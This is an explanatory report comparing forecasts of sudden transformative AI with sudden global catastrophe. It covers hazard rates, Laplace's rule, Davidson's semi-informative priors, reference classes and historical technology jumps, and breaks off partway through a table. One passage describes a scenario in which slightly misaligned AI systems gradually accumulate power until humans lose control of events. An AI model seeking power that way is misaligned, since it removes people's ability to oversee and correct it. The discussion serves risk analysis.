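# Sudden transformative AI and sudden catastrophe: which is more likely, and how forecasters compare them

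## What is being compared, and what counts as sudden

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The main forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years, whether by nuclear war, pandemic, AI or any other means. Neither has happened in modern history, but researchers, charities and some governments prepare for both, and anyone dividing money and attention between them has reason to ask which is more likely to come suddenly.

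The ranking depends heavily on definitions. Two people who agree on every fact can still rank the events in opposite orders if one of them counts a five-year famine as sudden, or equates the invention of an AI system with the upheaval it might later cause. Time spans cause as much confusion, because a 10% chance by 2036 is very different from a 10% chance by 2100. No study seems to have asked one group of forecasters to rank the two events on a shared definition, so a comparison has to use estimates that different people made, for different purposes, of somewhat different things.

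### Transformative AI

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, uses the term for AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He then narrows it to a kind of system he calls PASTA, AI that can do essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. The narrower definition helps forecasters by letting them ask when engineers might build such a system, but it shifts the subject from AI's effects to its capabilities. A company could run a PASTA for months before anything changed outside its own buildings, and the world would not yet have seen transformative AI in the broad sense. In this comparison, the term always refers to the effects, regardless of how the system works or whether it resembles a human mind.

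Sudden transformative AI can also be defined by economic growth, which statisticians could check. In the research that Karnofsky summarises, "explosive growth" means the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. It has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries. Output doubles in roughly 23 years at 3% growth, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%.

This definition would also count 30% growth from some other source, so a forecaster has to name AI as the cause separately. It can also register a transformation late, because output can lag behind events. A government that used AI to disarm its rivals, for example, would have changed the world well before any effect appeared in the national accounts.

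### Catastrophe

The threshold of 10% of people dead within five years comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. For the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" about nuclear, biological and AI risks. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the results in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

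Extinction, which the tournament defined as a world population below 5,000, is a far higher bar than catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gives 9% and 1%. The superforecasters' figure for catastrophe is nine times their figure for extinction, so how worried they appear depends heavily on which one is reported.

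People also speak of "existential catastrophe", often as a synonym for extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects extinction as a definition, in part because humanity will inevitably die out someday, and extinction a billion years from now is hardly what anyone is trying to prevent. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, gives Nick Bostrom's definition, which most of the field uses. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or permanent and drastic damage to what that life could have become.

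A permanent worldwide tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died early, while a plague that killed two billion people would not be one if the survivors rebuilt. "Global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition, according to the review. Counting deaths within a fixed period is cruder than using these concepts and misses much that matters, but forecasters can at least agree afterwards on whether the catastrophe they forecast happened.

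### Chance per year and chance over a period

Any probability of this kind belongs to a span of years, the horizon. To compare estimates with different horizons one converts them to a hazard rate: the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate *h* stays the same every year, the chance *P* that the event happens within *T* years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, and so h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

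A 10% chance over 75 years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 1 − 0.9^(1/75), or about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the chance over the next ten years is 1.4%.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, did the reverse calculation, from a yearly chance to a ten-year one, for natural pandemics on the scale of a million deaths. They counted four in the past hundred years, which gives a 4% chance per year and 33.5% for the next decade. (Adding up ten years at 4% would give 40%, which is too high because it counts a decade with two pandemics twice.) After considering other evidence, they gave a pooled estimate of 22%.

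A constant hazard rate is convenient and a sensible first guess for a large asteroid impact, but it often fits an invention poorly. In 2021, for example, Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Taken as exact, these figures imply a hazard of about 0.7% a year up to 2036, 2.4% a year from then to 2060, and 1% a year for the rest of the century. The average from 2021 to 2100 is about 1.4%, which doesn't match any of the three periods. The estimates are five years old and serve here only to show how the hazard can change over time. The yearly chance rises as research advances, then falls because a long run of failure would suggest the problem is harder than it looked.

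### Three meanings of "sudden"

Arguments over whether AI will arrive suddenly often run together a jump off the trend, a fast rate of change, and short warning.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, has the clearest definition of a jump (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks). A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes a measure of progress well above what one would expect from past progress. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If the best score on a test had been rising ten points a year and one new machine raised it by sixty at once, the discontinuity would equal six years of progress.

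The measure requires judgement, as the group admits, because someone has to decide which curve to extend. Over 10,000 years, world output roughly follows a single curve that rises ever more steeply. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an online essay, notes that this record can be called continuous, because one curve fits all of it, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution was abrupt on a scale of millennia. AI Impacts also excludes cases in which a quantity rises from zero for the first time, because the resulting jump is uninformative. For example, the first Xootr scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of Xootr scooters.

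AI progress can be fast without a sudden jump. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, calls this "continuous, but fast" and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years.

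Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using world economic output to classify the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Takeoff counts as slow if output completes a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and as fast otherwise. The test generalises to a doubling time of any *n* years: takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within 4*n* years before it first doubles within *n* years.

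Daniel Kokotajlo, in an analysis for AI Impacts, applied this general form to estimates of world output since prehistory and found only two periods that fail it. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. The other, for which records are sparser, is 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The test counts the industrial revolution as a slow takeoff, because growth had sped up in stages beforehand, and counts a change that took a millennium as a fast one. That is reasonable if the question is whether there were earlier signs of what was coming, but it is plainly not what most people mean by sudden.

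Christiano's test could also indicate a fast takeoff when the technology had developed slowly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows steadily but starts so small that it barely affects world output until it is close to transformative.

A reply posted under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple model of when this happens. Suppose AI can replace people in every job, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output equals human output, because the total goes from two units to four over the next year. Four years earlier, AI output was only 1/81 of human output, so the total has almost doubled since then. Ordinary human growth completes the doubling, which makes the takeoff slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the one-year doubling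 starts when AI has added only an eighth to world output, so takeoff is fast even though AI output grew smoothly. The dividing line is roughly a tripling each year.

Short warning is measured in calendar time. Bostrom's older scale, which Kokotajlo also quotes, calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. But how long an event lasts is separate from how much notice people get. A very quick event can follow a long warning, and steady change can still catch people out because they get used to each step and never reach a moment when they feel they must act.

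### Five hard cases

AI Impacts illustrates its measure with computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and publishes a rating list. In 2007 the top rating jumped by the equivalent of a bit over five years of earlier progress. *Historic trends in chess AI*, published by AI Impacts in 2020, describes what appears to be the same jump, but puts it at four years and dates it to 2008. The association moved to faster computers at about the time that a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, so part of the gain came from the change in test conditions. Even at five years, the jump had no effect on the world outside computer chess. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion a decade earlier. A jump in some measure of AI is therefore weak evidence of sudden transformative AI unless the measure is closely linked to what AI does in the world.

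If AI systems took over AI research and each month brought a fifth more progress than the month before, then after eighteen months the monthly pace would be almost 27 times the original, and the whole period would have delivered nearly thirteen years of progress at the old rate. No single month would break the pattern. AI Impacts says that a feedback loop of this sort would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could be much like one from a human point of view. A minister briefed only at the start and the end would see a thirteen-year jump, even though an engineer testing the systems weekly would see a smooth curve. Even after a sudden rise in AI capability, factories, hospitals and armies might take years to absorb what the laboratories had produced, in which case the onset of transformative AI would not be sudden.

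A nuclear exchange that lasts one hour, after weeks of open crisis, is clearly sudden in speed. It would also be a jump if it killed enough people. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so 800 million deaths would be more than thirteen years' worth. How much warning there was depends on who received it. The possibility of nuclear war has been public knowledge since the 1940s, but in this example diplomats had weeks of warning and a family in a target city had minutes. The hour of the exchange may also be the wrong period to measure. If most victims died of hunger after failed harvests, the deaths would be spread over months or years, and a severity threshold based on deaths would have to include that whole period.

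Samotsvety date the influenza pandemic that began in 1918 to the years 1918 to 1920, so it lasted about two years. This kind of contagion involves no jump, since each week's infections grow out of the last week's, but it can spread very fast and with little warning. Samotsvety also list four pandemics in the past century (COVID, HIV/AIDS, and the influenza pandemics of 1957–58 and 1968). HIV/AIDS has killed people over decades, and excluding it as too slow lowers the yearly base rate from 4% to 3% and the ten-year probability from 33.5% to about 26%. Requiring suddenness therefore removes more than a fifth of the probability, in a field with good data.

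The last case is gradual and has no specific date. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who describes a view of Christiano's in which AI systems slightly out of line with human interests gain more and more power until people no longer steer events. Spread over decades, this is neither a jump nor fast, but it could still come without effective warning, because people might notice only when they could no longer reverse it. It would certainly be transformative AI, and on Bostrom's definition it could be an existential catastrophe. Yet it might kill no one, and it takes too long to be sudden, so it lies outside both halves of the comparison. A low probability of *sudden* catastrophe therefore should not reassure people who fear this outcome most.

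### A two-year threshold and a fair comparison

In the rest of this report, an onset is sudden if more than half of the change happens within two years. For a catastrophe, the change is the deaths it causes. For transformative AI, it is the effect on the world. In the economic version, growth would have to rise from a few percent to over 30% a year, with more than half of that rise within two years.

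The two-year threshold is a convention. It includes the 1918 pandemic and an eighteen-month feedback loop whose results reach the economy quickly. A one-month threshold would exclude nearly every candidate except a nuclear exchange, and a ten-year threshold would include changes that governments could respond to through ordinary legislation. The two-year threshold doesn't require a jump or a short warning. Warning time deserves separate treatment because preparation depends on it so heavily.

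Existing forecasts seldom use this window. A disaster that killed 2.1% of humanity every year for five years would count as a catastrophe in the tournament, although no two-year period would contain more than about 40% of the deaths. The tournament's probability of catastrophe is therefore an upper limit on its forecasters' probability of sudden catastrophe. The tournament does exclude some slower disasters, such as one that killed 1% of humanity a year for twenty years.

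This problem is worse for AI forecasts, because many give only an arrival date and no limit on how long the change takes. Those that do address speed use their own time windows. Davidson's figure of three years for AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to 100% would probably meet the two-year threshold, since even at a steady pace AI would gain the ability to do more than half of all jobs in two years. But the figure covers only what AI could do, and employers might take much longer to use it.

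Two forecasts can be compared only if they cover the same length of time or are converted to a common rate. Karnofsky gave transformative AI a little over 10% by 2036, and the median superforecaster gave catastrophe 9% by 2100. These probabilities are nearly equal, but the first covers 15 years and the second covers 78. As hazard rates they are about 0.7% and 0.12% a year, a ratio of nearly six to one. This conversion assumes that each hazard is constant over time, which it may not be.

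Even then, the six-to-one ratio does not compare the probabilities of sudden events. Karnofsky's number has no onset window and the superforecasters' number has a five-year window, so both need to be reduced to fit a two-year window, probably by different amounts. The comparison also needs to specify severity for both AI and catastrophe, because engineers are normally more likely to build a PASTA than the PASTA is to push world growth above 30%, just as catastrophe is more likely than extinction.

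The two outcomes can also overlap, because the tournament's overall catastrophe figure includes deaths caused by AI. An AI system that transformed the world and killed a tenth of its people in the same year would count as both, so the two probabilities are not shares of a single whole. People may also repeat an estimate without the condition it depends on. Karnofsky gave a chance of 50% or more that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events, but only if transformative AI had arrived. Multiplying that by his two-thirds chance that it arrives this century gives at least about one in three.

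## Giving a probability to something that has never happened

People ordinarily judge how likely an event is by counting how often it has happened. Transformative AI has never happened, and neither has a catastrophe in modern times, so this method gives both a rate of zero, which nobody believes. Forecasters therefore need a way to get a probability above zero from a run of years without the event. The best-known method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It is crude, but it treats both events alike, so it shows how far forecasters can rank them using only the number of years without each.

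### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for an event that has not happened in any of the past N years.

Suppose the event has the same chance *p* in every year, but nobody knows what *p* is. Before looking at any history, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of N quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)^N. Averaging this over all the values *p* might take gives 1/(N + 1). By the same step, the chance of N + 1 quiet years in a row is 1/(N + 2). Someone who has already lived through N quiet years finds the chance of one more by dividing 1/(N + 2) by 1/(N + 1), which gives (N + 1)/(N + 2). The chance that the event happens next year is whatever remains:

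1/(N + 2).

Repeating the step for *m* further years gives the chance of at least one event in that time:

m/(N + m + 1).

*Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a 2021 chapter on forecasting, illustrates the rule with someone who was late to their first two meetings. The rule gives them a one-in-four chance of being on time for the third.

Each year without the event lowers the estimate a little, because it is evidence that *p* is small. The risk over a long period is therefore lower than under a constant hazard rate. A constant 1.4% a year gives about 28% over 24 years, while the rule, starting from the same 1.4%, gives 25%.

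### A near-tie

Historians of AI usually date the field from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. Seventy years of research have not produced transformative AI, so N is 70. Among catastrophes, nuclear war has the clearest starting point. The Soviet Union became the second state with the bomb in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. The table applies the rule to both events as of 2026, using these and other reasonable start dates.

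| Event | Counting from | Years without it | Chance next year | Chance within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 1945, first digital computer | 81 | 1.2% | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 1956, Dartmouth conference | 70 | 1.4% | 25% |
| Transformative AI | 2000, computing power to match a brain becomes affordable | 26 | 3.6% | 47% |
| Nuclear war | 1949, two states have the bomb | 77 | 1.3% | 24% |
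| Nuclear war | 1960, a rough date for very large arsenals | 66 | 1.5% | 26% |

With the standard start dates, the probabilities of the two events over 24 years differ by less than two percentage points. Starting the count for AI eleven years earlier, with the first digital computer, makes nuclear war more likely than AI, while starting it in 2000 makes AI about twice as likely as nuclear war. The order depends on the start date, which the rule does not specify.

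The rule also gives mild and extreme versions of an event the same probability if neither has happened over the same period, because it counts only the time that has passed. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1949, and no nuclear war has killed a tenth of humanity in that time, so the rule assigns 24% to both. It also assigns 25% both to transformative AI and to transformative AI with a sudden onset, although the second is only one form of the first. A sensible fix is to apply the rule to the broader event and then multiply by the chance that it takes the extreme form.

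The rule gives 25% × *s* for sudden transformative AI, where *s* is the chance that transformative AI, if it comes, comes suddenly. It gives 24% × *k* for sudden nuclear catastrophe, where *k* is the chance that a nuclear war, if it starts, kills more than a tenth of humanity, most of them within two years. Which is larger depends almost entirely on whether *s* exceeds *k*. A count of quiet years contains no information about *s* or *k*, so ranking the two events requires other evidence.

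### Where the rule goes wrong

At the start, when N is zero, the rule gives a probability of one half. If the scientists at Dartmouth had used it, they would have expected an even chance of human-level AI in the first year of trying. Davidson (2021) calculates in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that they would also have expected a 91% chance of it within ten years. By the same reasoning, the world faced an even chance of nuclear war in 1950. People had good grounds for lower figures in both cases, since ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year and great powers rarely fight all-out wars, but the rule cannot take such knowledge into account.

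An estimate that starts too high stays too high for a long time. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Someone using Laplace's rule would guess that it will stand for about another month, but most buildings last far longer.

The probability also depends on the length of each trial. Davidson gets 91% by treating each year as one trial. Two-year trials would give 83% and monthly trials 99%, even though the facts about AI research are the same. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade counts as a single trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%. If it counts as ten one-year trials, the chance is 48%, and it approaches 50% as the trials get shorter.

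Their solution is to stop counting trials. They assume that events arrive at some unknown average rate, and they choose a prior for that rate that stays the same whether one measures time in days or centuries. (Each possible rate λ gets a weight proportional to 1/λ.) If S events have happened in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next *t* years is

1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1).

For an event that has never happened, S is zero and the formula becomes *t*/(T + *t*). In this case the prior alone would imply that the event can never happen, so Sevilla and Erdil add one imaginary past event. They get the same formula from Laplace's rule by making the slices of time infinitely thin.

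Over the next 24 years, the new formula gives a 25.5% probability for transformative AI and 23.8% for nuclear war. Both are within half a percentage point of the original rule's results, because the length of a trial hardly matters after seven decades, though it matters a lot when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the new formula's results are still too optimistic at the start. They advise against relying on it when the record is short and there was good reason from the outset to expect a long wait.

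### Semi-informative priors

Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% with a figure that the forecaster has to defend, the first-trial probability. This is the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds, judged before anyone has seen a failure. If it is 1/F, then after N failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(F + N), and the chance of success within *m* years is

m/(F + N + m − 1).

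Laplace's rule is the special case in which F equals 2. If F is 300, there is an even chance of success within the first 299 years.

These formulas depend on a judgement about how quickly repeated failure should lower an estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 1/100 and fifty years of failure follow. Davidson can set his model so that the estimate falls to 1/600, 1/150 or 1/105. He thinks a fall to 1/600 is too large, because the fifty failures were never very surprising, and a fall to 1/105 is too small. The formulas use the setting that gives 1/150.

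When the first-trial probability is low, failures barely reduce the estimate for the next trial. Suppose a traveller has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she began by giving rain a 1 in 2 chance each day, she should now give it 1 in 12. If she began at 1 in 50, she should only move to 1 in 60. Seventy years without success are therefore weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than they seem. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI a very low chance of arriving soon must have believed, before research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

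His own first-trial probability is 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. With trials counted from 1956 and no success by the end of 2020, that gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Using 1/300 in the formula above, with N now at 70, gives about 6% for the next 24 years, a quarter of Laplace's figure.

Besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson tries a version in which each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers is a trial. In another version, a trial is each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. He argues that ten years of work by a large and growing field should count for more than ten years by a small one.

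The central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8% if attempts are counted in researcher-years, and rises to 15% if they are counted in computing power. The estimates are higher because both inputs were growing unusually fast, so many attempts would fall within a few calendar years. Davidson assumed that the stock of AI research was growing by 11% a year, while the number of researchers in American research and development as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year. The computing estimate is more speculative, relying partly on guesses about how much computation a human brain performs by the age of thirty and how much computation evolution needed to produce a human brain.

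He then combines the versions. Each starts with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Versions that gave a high probability to AGI by 2020 lose weight because it didn't arrive. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the model, puts the chance before 2050 at about 11%.

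Davidson also calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 if it had not arrived by 2025. It drops from 8% to 4.6%, mostly because eleven years are left instead of sixteen. The hazard rate falls only from about 0.5% a year to 0.4%.

These estimates deliberately leave out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It could equally make them too low once systems get close. He meant the figures as a starting point, to be revised using evidence about capabilities and progress.

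They are also figures for the arrival of AGI. The probability of sudden transformative AI is the 11% multiplied by the chance that AGI transforms the world and does so within about two years. A chance of one half would give 5.5%, and one in ten would give about 1%. The base rate of sudden jumps in other technologies helps estimate that chance, but Davidson's model does not.

A fair comparison has to correct nuclear war in the same way. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 for both events, they nearly tie, each with about a 6% chance over the next 24 years. If nuclear war instead gets 1/50, based on all-out wars between leading powers, its chance rises to 16% while AI's stays at 6%. Giving AI 1/50 and nuclear war 1/300 produces 17% for AI and 6% for nuclear war. The order now depends on the first-trial probability, as it did before on the start date, but forecasters can at least use evidence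 to choose the first-trial probability.

The academics who reviewed Davidson's report mostly objected to the use of a single number rather than to the 8% itself. One contrasted a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. A forecaster would give heads a probability of one half for either coin but knows much more about the first, and a single figure hides that difference. He would have preferred a set of estimates with a degree of confidence attached to each. He also thought the model dealt poorly with change, since a breakthrough, or a government hostile to AI research, would alter the yearly chance. On presentation, *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) criticises papers that scatter their key assumptions through the text.

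Another objection to Davidson's basic model is that it makes AGI most likely in the first year of research and less likely in every year after that. If the true chance is low at first and then high for a few decades, the model's estimates will be least accurate for the early years, including its estimate of the probability by 2036. Davidson tested a variant in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, so the yearly chance starts near zero, climbs and then slowly declines. After about fifty years, the two models agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough for a rough figure, but a factor of two is far larger than the small gap between AI and nuclear war under Laplace's rule.

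### Choosing the reference class

Anyone defending a first-trial probability has to say which past cases the new one resembles, and there is usually more than one good answer. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* considers a question from November 2021 about whether Joe Biden would still be president on 1 November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, or 84%. Excluding presidents who had left office by the same point in their terms raised the figure to 92%. Actuarial tables for a man of 78 gave 85%. Biden was still president on that date, but all three figures made that likely, so the outcome doesn't show which reference class was best.

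Estimates from the reference classes for transformative AI vary far more. One class consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. Davidson lists eleven successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. An optimistic reading gives a first-trial probability of 1/50, which implies about a 17% chance over the next 24 years. He prefers 1/300 because the list includes only projects that worked.

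AI also belongs with inventions that transformed work and society, which are very rare. Davidson assumes there have been two, presumably agriculture and industry. Two in about 12,000 years would be 1 in 6,000 a year. But technology now advances much faster than it did in the Bronze Age, and when he spreads the two cases over the amount of technological progress instead of over years, the figure rises to 1 in 130, more than forty times as high. He treats that as an upper limit for AGI, since some other invention might be the next to transform society. It implies a chance of at most 11% over the next 24 years.

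A sceptic might prefer a still wider reference class. Karnofsky considers the argument that this century is one of between 1,000 and 100,000 in the human story, so the prior chance that it is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. He replies that this century is visibly atypical, because the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history. He still starts from about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundredth of his own estimate, and relies on more specific evidence to make up the difference.

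Catastrophe has the same difficulty. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 gives a 24% chance of one in the next 24 years, whatever its severity. For pandemics, Sevilla and Erdil cite a list with three that killed more than 3% of the world's people, the earliest in the second century. Because that record starts with a pandemic, the first case is not evidence of how frequent they are, and the exponent in their formula becomes −S instead of −(S + 1). Over about 1,860 years, the formula gives just under 4% for the next 24, a sixth of the nuclear figure. The 3% threshold is also lower than a tenth of humanity. The pandemic record is much longer than the nuclear one, but nearly all of it comes from a world without modern medicine, air travel or biological laboratories.

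Different reference classes can give contradictory probabilities. Since 1800, no disaster has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. Laplace's rule, starting in 1800, gives such a disaster a 10% chance in the next 24 years. Starting in 1949, it gives a 24% chance to a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity over the same period. But any such war would also count as a disaster, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The contradiction comes from applying the rule separately to overlapping events with different start dates. A forecaster has to choose one class, or weights for several, before comparing the result with anything else.

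Forecasters have so much freedom in choosing a reference class that it is easy to pick one that suits the conclusion. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its reference class was candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president", which by definition excluded anyone who had won. The chapter recommends using the simplest class available, adjusted only for plainly important and objective facts, or averaging over many classes so that no one choice dominates. Davidson's approach is closer to averaging. He calls all his arguments from reference classes fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

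### Breaking an event into steps

Forecasters can also divide the rare event into more familiar parts. This can help because, as Goodwin and Wright explain in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, people can't intuitively grasp the difference between a probability of 0.00001 and one of 0.0000001. They can, however, judge the events that would have to come first, which are often common enough to have a record. The forecaster draws a tree of these events, estimates the probability of each branch and multiplies the probabilities along the path to the rare event.

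People often forget that each probability in the chain has to be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose a sudden transformation requires AI to take over AI research, the supply of chips to keep up, and companies to adopt the results quickly. If each has a 50% chance when considered alone, multiplying gives 12.5%. But if AI has taken over AI research, there is probably plenty of money for chips and strong pressure to adopt the results. If the second and third steps each have an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all three is 32%.

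Small errors of this kind build up. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%, and few people can reliably tell an 80% step from a 95% one. Anyone who wants to make an outcome look unlikely need only divide it into enough stages and be modest about each. Forecasters call this the multiple stage fallacy. It is a familiar enough worry that Good Judgment, a forecasting company, added a question about it when 21 superforecasters reviewed a report on the risk from power-seeking AI, according to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

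A tree can also have too few branches. A catastrophe happens if any one route leads to it, but a forecaster can only add up the routes that come to mind. An analyst in 1930 who listed every way to kill a tenth of humanity before the end of the century would not have listed nuclear war. Leaving out routes makes the final probability too low, as does dividing a route into too many steps. Missing routes probably matter more for catastrophe, which could come from war, disease, AI or something nobody has thought of, than for transformative AI, which by definition comes through AI. But there are also several possible routes to transformative AI, and an argument that one research approach will fail is only weak evidence against the others.

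Judging the whole event at once is biased in the other direction. Goodwin and Wright describe a machine with 100 parts, each with a 90% chance of working. People tend to anchor on the 90% and overestimate the chance that all the parts will work together. If the parts fail independently, that chance is less than 3 in 100,000. Decomposition corrects this mistake, and the low answer is right when the steps are independent and each has its own track record.

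Requiring more steps does not necessarily make an event less likely in the near future. Davidson tested a version of his model in which AGI requires several separate achievements and it is unknown how many of them researchers have already made. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one required achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Extra requirements make success in the early decades very unlikely, but those decades have passed, so more of the probability falls in the years ahead. A forecaster who also believed that several of the achievements were far off would get a lower figure, but would need evidence about the present state of AI to support that belief.

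### How well any method copes with rare events

Goodwin and Wright judge forecasting methods by calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 10% of the days for which she gave a 10% chance of rain. Forecasts of extremely unlikely events can be perfectly calibrated when the odds are known, as in the UK lottery they describe, where any given set of numbers had one chance in 13,983,816. But nobody knows the odds of wars and inventions, and there are too few outcomes to check a forecast against.

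They identify six causes of poor calibration. There may be few past cases, or the past cases may come from a world that has since changed and happen to include no extreme events. Statistical models may assume the wrong probability distribution. Many financial models assume that share prices follow a normal distribution, under which the Black Monday crash of 1987 was a fall of 20 standard deviations, which should never occur in the lifetime of the universe. Forecasters may also mistake correlation for cause, rely on mental shortcuts such as how easily an example comes to mind, or be so used to seeing a problem one way that they miss what is changing.

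These problems all affect both events, though not equally. A change in the underlying system seems the most serious for AI, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown so much since 1956 that the early decades may be a poor guide. For catastrophe, the lack of extreme cases is probably worse. Forecasters can partly make up for it by extrapolating from smaller disasters, although people can only study a history that humanity survived.

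Experts don't necessarily do better than the formulas. Goodwin and Wright cite a review in which experts judged well in six studies and badly in nine. They did well where the task was part of their daily work and they quickly learned whether they had been right. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. In another study, life insurance underwriters, who may wait twenty years to learn whether a judgement was sound, did little better than lay people. No one has had feedback on a forecast of transformative AI or of the death of a tenth of humanity, so experience in either field doesn't guarantee good probabilities.

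Using a group helps somewhat. In the Delphi method, panel members give estimates anonymously, see what the others said and then revise. Goodwin and Wright report that Delphi panels did better than a simple average of individual judgements in twelve studies, did worse in two and tied in two. In one experiment, people who saw the others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only numbers or no feedback, but their changes tended to be improvements. Most Delphi exercises exchange only numbers. Many of the tests also used students in simplified tasks, so they are weak evidence about how a panel would handle an unprecedented disaster.

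Goodwin and Wright compare these methods with statistical forecasting, structured use of analogies, prediction markets and scenario planning, and conclude that all of them are problematic for rare events. They see two remedies. An organisation can protect itself against bad events while staying free to benefit from good ones, whether or not it can predict them. It can also make people challenge their own assumptions, for instance by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the panel's forecast.

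## How often technologies jump, and whether AI should

Under Laplace's rule, the ranking of the two events depended on two unknown shares. One is the chance that transformative AI, if it comes, comes suddenly, which could happen through a jump in the technology itself. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts collected jumps in other technologies to find out how common they are. Its results offer a starting figure for AI, before considering how AI differs from those technologies.

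### Collecting the jumps

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a cash bounty, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each suggestion, they looked for historical data on something natural to measure. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, this could be the weight of cotton one worker cleaned in a day or the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth. They skipped measures that nobody tries to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished, and the completed work covers 38 trends in 21 areas.

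The researchers measured each jump by how many years the gain would have taken on the earlier trend, minus the years that had passed since the last record. They usually treated the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential. Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, reached 600 units five years ago, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was more than 100 years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it.

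The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of more than ten years, which came from 63 separate events, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page last substantially updated in 2020. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The other 53 were smaller or less certain. Of these, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 departures from trends too unclear to make the departure remarkable. These are the ten:

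| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a steamship | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
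| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
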